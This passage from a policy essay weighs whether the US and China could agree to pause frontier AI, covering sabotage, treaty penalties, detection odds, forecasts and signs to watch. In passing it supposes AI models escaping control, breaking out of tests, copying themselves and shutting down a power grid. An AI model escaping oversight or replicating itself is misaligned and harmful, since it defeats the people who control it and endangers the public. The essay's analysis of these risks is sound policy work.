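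The dispute is partly about who would be the aggressor. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that seeking total dominance is the coercive act and that stopping it is self-defence. It adds that norms adapt, since mutual assured destruction would once have sounded absurd too. That may be right in principle, but in a crisis the state under attack would decide how to respond, and it would probably claim that its project was ordinary commercial development.

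The closest real cases are the attacks on Iran's nuclear program. The United States and Israel reportedly used a computer worm, Stuxnet, to destroy many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The attacks did a lot of damage, but after the bombing Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for its most highly enriched uranium. Unlike China, Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

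Sabotage is a weak substitute for an agreement, though fear of it might discourage an openly declared race to superintelligence. If the United States and China began burying their data centres or keeping new ones off public records, that would suggest they were preparing to survive an attack rather than trying to avoid provoking one.

### Waivers and disputed breaches

A penalty makes cheating less attractive only if the cheat expects to suffer it. In the earlier example, a state gains 16 points from a secret project but loses 2 if caught, so inspectors have to catch 89% of violations to deter cheating. A trade penalty worth another 6 points would lower that to 67%. If Beijing expected Washington to waive the penalty half the time, they would have to catch 76%.

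Beijing has seen Washington waive such penalties. Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously, but Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it. Under the resulting deal, ByteDance would keep a significant stake and apparently control of the algorithm, according to CNAS (2025). In July 2025 the administration also reportedly froze new export restrictions to help trade talks, as Tom's Hardware noted.

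Before a government can punish a breach, it has to establish that one occurred. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, just under the 500-kilometre limit. The two governments argued for five years before the treaty collapsed.

AI offers more room for such arguments. The November export rule covers data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies in China and other embargoed countries, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Rival governments could argue for years about what "significant" means. A numerical threshold would be better, but a company might still evade it by splitting one training run into several and calling them separate models.

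The first breach would probably be small, such as a company exceeding the cap by 10% and blaming a counting error. Bombing the data centre would be reckless, and ending all trade nearly as bad, but ignoring the overrun would invite a larger one. The agreement would need a modest, automatic penalty, such as a three-month ban on training for the company responsible.

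## Whether either state would join early or late

A penalty such as a three-month ban on training would worry a company whose next model is a routine upgrade, but it would do little to deter a company or state whose next model might take over AI research. The same agreement could therefore hold one year and fail the next, depending on how close the participants are to a decisive advance.

An early pause begins before there is strong evidence of danger and while breakout still takes a long time, say a year or more. A late pause begins when the evidence is strong and a decisive capability is near. At present the United States would probably refuse an early pause even if China offered one, while China might accept one that let it catch up. At the late stage, China would have more reason to want a halt than the United States, which would be closer to winning.

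The evidence of danger may still be ambiguous when breakout time becomes short. This is the worst case, because a pause would then be both hard to justify and hard to keep.

### The two arguments

The argument for an early pause goes like this:

1. When a decisive capability is years away, a few months of secret progress are worth little.
2. A cheat needs those years, so inspectors have time to find the project and the other state has time to respond.
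3. A forbidden training run still takes thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms will shrink that number.
4. Nobody has yet trained the model that the other state would most want to steal.
5. Therefore an early pause is easier to keep than a late one.

The fourth premise deserves more attention. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) warn in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. A state that stole the weights could break out about as fast as it could copy and run them.

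If the premises are right, an early pause would last, but it doesn't follow that anyone would agree to it. A government would have to give up economic growth and perhaps military strength because of a danger that many of its own advisers doubt. Its negotiators would also have to ban more than necessary, since they would not yet know which AI abilities matter.

The argument for waiting starts from politics:

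1. Governments accept costly limits only when the danger is obvious to people who do not study it.
2. By then, tests and accidents will have shown which abilities to forbid.
3. Monitoring equipment that is now in small trials will be ready.
4. Therefore a late pause is easier to agree on than an early one.

The third premise is only partly true, because the equipment will improve but hidden training runs will also get smaller. The bigger problem is that the progress that supplies the evidence also increases what a state could gain by cheating.

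Evidence that AI is powerful makes cheating more attractive, while evidence that nobody can control it makes cheating less attractive, because the cheating state would mostly endanger itself. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* attributes Cold War cooperation to a shared belief that a nuclear launch by misunderstanding would be devastating for both sides. A model that hacks whatever its operator chooses does not encourage a similar belief about AI. A model that breaks out of a test might, but the breakout would also show how well the model can hack, which makes cheating more attractive.

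### Temptation and time in numbers

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating undetected and L is the loss from being caught. Suppose L is 2 and cheating early on would gain 3. Inspectors would then have to catch 60% of violations. If the gain rose to 9 later, with a decisive capability in reach, they would have to catch about 82%. If both states also came to dread a renewed race, so that L rose to 6, the requirement would fall back to 60%. But the loss has to grow in proportion to the gain to keep the requirement at 60%, and a president seems much more likely to notice the larger gain than the larger loss.

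In the second example, inspectors take six months to detect a secret project, and the other state takes three more to respond, for instance by restarting its own training. If the breakout time is 18 months, the pause survives because the response comes nine months before the cheating state would finish. If it is three months, the cheating state finishes three months before inspectors detect the project.

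The difference is starker when the two are combined. This example replaces the fixed six months with a 10% chance of finding the project in any given month. With 18 months to breakout and three months for the response, inspectors have 15 months to find the project and a 79% chance of doing so, well above the 60% they need. With three months to breakout, the response takes up all the time, so inspectors have no chance of catching the cheat soon enough, although they need an 82% chance.

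Faster research shortens breakout time even if the treaty doesn't change. Lifland and colleagues estimate that, because of AI, Anthropic now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to. At that speed, 18 months of work takes under 11 months, and the nine spare months shrink to less than two. A hidden project would have fewer chips than Anthropic and would probably speed up less.

### How much of the early period is left

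There may be very little time to join early. All the forecasters in the November update think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows down. By then, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

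The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Even in the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been below 4%. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

A forecast that moved this far in three months could move back, and it depends heavily on one company and one guess about causes. But the forecasters changed their minds even though they had strong reasons to distrust the new number, which their own model had nearly ruled out. It seems wise to plan for the early period to last months, though it could last years.

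American law is too slow for early restraint, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect around July 2028 at the earliest. Domestic slowdowns would help somewhat. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project models a rule that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than the American lead over China.

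The two countries will not leave the early period at the same time. China is behind and has fewer chips, so its own breakout would take longer unless it stole an American model. An American president could be weeks from a decisive capability while China's leaders still believed they had a year.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools people's predictions, think a formal US–China agreement to limit frontier AI is unlikely before 2029. They put the chance at 7% in November 2025, according to a list of related questions on the page *Chinese chips sold to Russia by 2030*, and at 9% by June 2026, according to *US restricts compute before 2026?*.

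Forecasters give higher odds on looser questions. In October 2024, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* showed 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040, but a treaty that only monitors AI would also count. Manifold's thinly traded market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* showed a 23% chance of a moratorium with serious enforcement before 2034. These forecasts all predate the summer's break-ins and the incident channel, so they may be a little low. Even if the true chance of an agreement before 2029 is twice what Metaculus showed, the superhuman researcher will probably arrive before an agreement does.

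### What has moved the two governments so far

Comparing early 2025 with the end of 2026 separates what the governments now talk about from what they have accepted.

| | Early 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American words | Vance warns against excessive regulation | Trump does not mind guardrails that keep America from falling far behind China |
| American procedures | Trump revokes the reporting rule for large training runs | Voluntary access before release, outside audits, an agreed incident channel |
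| American limits | None | None on training; one company withdrew two models for nearly three weeks |
| Chinese words | Ding compares safeguards to a car's brakes | Xi warns of "loss of control" |
| Chinese procedures | Registration and content tests | The same, plus an agreed dialogue and incident channel |
| Chinese limits | None on capability | None on capability |

Both governments changed their words and procedures, but neither accepted a limit on capability. The procedures are also not firmly established. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the American testing process voluntary, contested and incomplete. It lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and armed forces with a stake in the subject and finds that none is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI.

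Hacking seems to have influenced Washington most. The June order, issued before the companies disclosed their break-ins, set up a classified testing process centred on cyberattacks. Bessent proposed the incident channel after those disclosures. Beijing's language began to change earlier, in April 2025, but its state security minister also singled out American models as a danger. Both governments have responded to things that look like an attack. Forecasts of AI improving itself have so far led to a paragraph in a Chinese standards document and some American draft bills.

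The companies reacted more strongly than either government. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on their new models after the July disclosures, then largely restarted once they had strengthened their internal safeguards. So evidence can lead developers to stop training very quickly, but they stopped only until they had dealt with the immediate problem, not until there was proof that people can control stronger models.

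Nuclear history follows a similar pattern. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments opened for signature a convention that required prompt notice of nuclear accidents but did not limit reactors. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow had a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground. A bad scare quickly produces procedures, and then perhaps a limit that exempts what both states most want to keep. The break-ins of 2026 did far less harm than Chernobyl, so an incident channel is about what one would expect from them.

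### Narrow deals, or something more

Most analysts expected little from the autumn summits, and they were right. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little agreement. A former Trump official went further: "There isn't a deal to be had on AI," the official told Politico, as quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Don’t Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit*.

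Former officials who have negotiated with China are gloomier about the prospects for talks than safety experts who attend track-two dialogues. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, asked seven former officials and six safety experts to rate 12 possible topics. The former officials gave only two better than even odds of a productive dialogue, nuclear risk and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The safety experts were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample is small and drawn from one diplomat's contacts and their referrals, but the former officials know how such talks fail.

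Others are less pessimistic. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers should not count them out either. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argued before the Beijing summit that these talks could go better than the earlier failed ones. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects that this would turn a dialogue about reducing risks into an arms control negotiation.

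The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Hardly anyone expects a slowdown deal in the next few months, and the pessimists' success in September is weak evidence of what the same leaders would do after a serious accident.

### America and China, early and late

The odds below for each state assume that the other has made a serious offer of pacing or a pause, on terms that do not obviously favour the state making the offer. They are guesses, because neither state has made such an offer.

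America would probably turn down an early pause, with perhaps a one in ten chance of accepting. When the company heads called for a slowdown in September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added "Whoever wins AI, wins!" (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* also raises the concern that an agreement would bind whichever side honoured it and give the other an advantage, since AI has no equivalent of the naval tonnage that negotiators could measure in the 1920s.

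A 1970 missile negotiation shows how a country with a technological lead tends to handle an early limit. The United States was about to deploy missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any. Washington proposed a ban that covered tests, which would have left only America with a working design, and demanded inspections on Soviet soil. Moscow proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up. The two sides accepted neither proposal. The Soviet Union deployed its own version about five years later, on larger missiles that American planners came to fear. Henry Kissinger, who had been the president's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about where this would lead.

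Trump is the best reason to doubt this pessimism about Washington. He went from "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails" in under two months, he can act without Congress for a while, and he likes deals. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argued in 2025 that his transactional approach might create unexpected openings with Beijing. Altman has tried flattery, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

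China's odds of joining early are better, perhaps one in three, but only if the terms let it catch up. Its leaders care a good deal about spreading existing AI, and they accepted the incident channel within a week. China would not agree to a freeze. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior state. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century have made officials wary of deals that could lock the country into second place.

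Lifland proposes that the United States test Beijing's willingness to slow down by pausing AI research now, partly to show that it is serious, and then negotiating hard for a joint slowdown. If China was plainly determined to race, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing. A three-month pause might give up nearly half of a seven-month lead, but it would counter the common Chinese suspicion that slowdown proposals from Washington are a way of keeping the American lead.

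China's nuclear record is evidence against even one in three. Kimmel notes that Beijing appears to be racing for parity in warheads rather than negotiating from behind, and sees this as the better parallel for AI. If Chinese leaders take the same approach to AI, they will discuss limits only once they have caught up. That might happen sooner than with warheads, though, because the gap in models is far smaller.

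Whether America would join late is the hardest case to judge, because so much depends on the kind of evidence. After an accident that everybody could see, such as an escaped model shutting down a power grid for days, the odds of America accepting a pause of a few months might be about even. If the only evidence was a set of laboratory tests showing that the next model would be decisive, one in five seems more realistic. Bessent told the Wall Street Journal in April that "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", and an official who believes that will not stop when America is close to winning.

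A frightening discovery can also speed up a race, which is the main reason to think even odds are too high. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, a committee of leading American scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. He had strong evidence that the weapon would be terrible, and he took that as a reason not to let Moscow get it first.

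Of the four cases, China agreeing to a joint halt at a late stage is the most likely, at perhaps two in three. If China knew that the United States was about to build a decisive system, it would have reason to agree, because the alternative would be permanent second place or worse. It would insist on inspecting American laboratories. But Beijing might not know, because the decisive model would be unreleased, China has no clearly empowered body to judge American warnings, and many of its experts would dismiss them as a trick. China might also prefer to steal the training recipe, which would bring it nearly level with the United States, with its best chance yet to overtake.

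Late in the development of frontier AI, China would most want a halt when the United States had the most to lose from one. A late pause would probably require an accident that frightens US leaders, and even then it would be the hardest kind of pause to maintain.

### Signing early and stopping later

One way around the problem is to sign an agreement early but have it take effect later. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a conditional treaty that would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, expanded to include China's, would decide when that had happened. Wagman likewise wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not depend on trust.

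A treaty that required a halt only once a model crossed a set threshold would be easier to justify than a pause, because neither state would have to stop anything at first. Trump's condition about not falling behind would not be an obstacle to signing. The temptation to continue development would return when a model crossed the threshold, because the advantage from continuing would then be greatest. The state that owned the model would also have a strong reason to dispute the test.

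The advantage is that inspectors could install monitors beforehand. With monitors and agreed responses already in place, detection might take two months instead of six, and the response two weeks instead of three months. The pause would then hold for any breakout time longer than two and a half months, instead of only those longer than nine, so it would narrowly cover the three-month case. This is probably the most promising design for governments that will not stop now, but it works only if they let inspectors in well before the threshold.

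### Signs to watch

The most useful signs cost the state something or are hard to reverse.

| What to watch | Toward a pause | Away from one |
|---|---|---|
| The AI dialogue | A round with engineers present and limits on the agenda | More missed rounds, or diplomats reading statements |
| The incident channel | A warning that both governments confirm | A government learns of a serious incident from the press |
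| American law | Congress passes growth limits and pays for inspectors | Congress overrides state laws without setting federal limits |
| Chinese regulation | Tests for hacking and self-copying, extended to internal models | Checks on content only |
| Chips | Washington offers looser controls in exchange for a limit | New curbs with no offer attached |
| Data centres | One state invites the other to test monitoring equipment | Either state starts to bury or hide large sites |
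| Companies | Training stops that outlast the fault that caused them | Quick restarts, or larger runs that nobody outside can inspect |

Who attends the dialogue should be the easiest of these signs to interpret. R Street complains that Beijing sent non-technical representatives to the talks under Biden, so a Chinese delegation that included model testers would be a real change. The signs on chips are currently unfavorable. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the November curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the détente.

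Dealings between AI companies could give an early hint of what the two governments can agree on. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models. If two American rivals cannot complete a deal on models that are already public, Washington and Beijing will struggle to reach one on secret models.

It would be easy to read too much into another sentence from the Miami summit about keeping AI under human control, which Beijing has called for since 2023. A named capability, a number, or a date for exchanging lists of data centres would be new.
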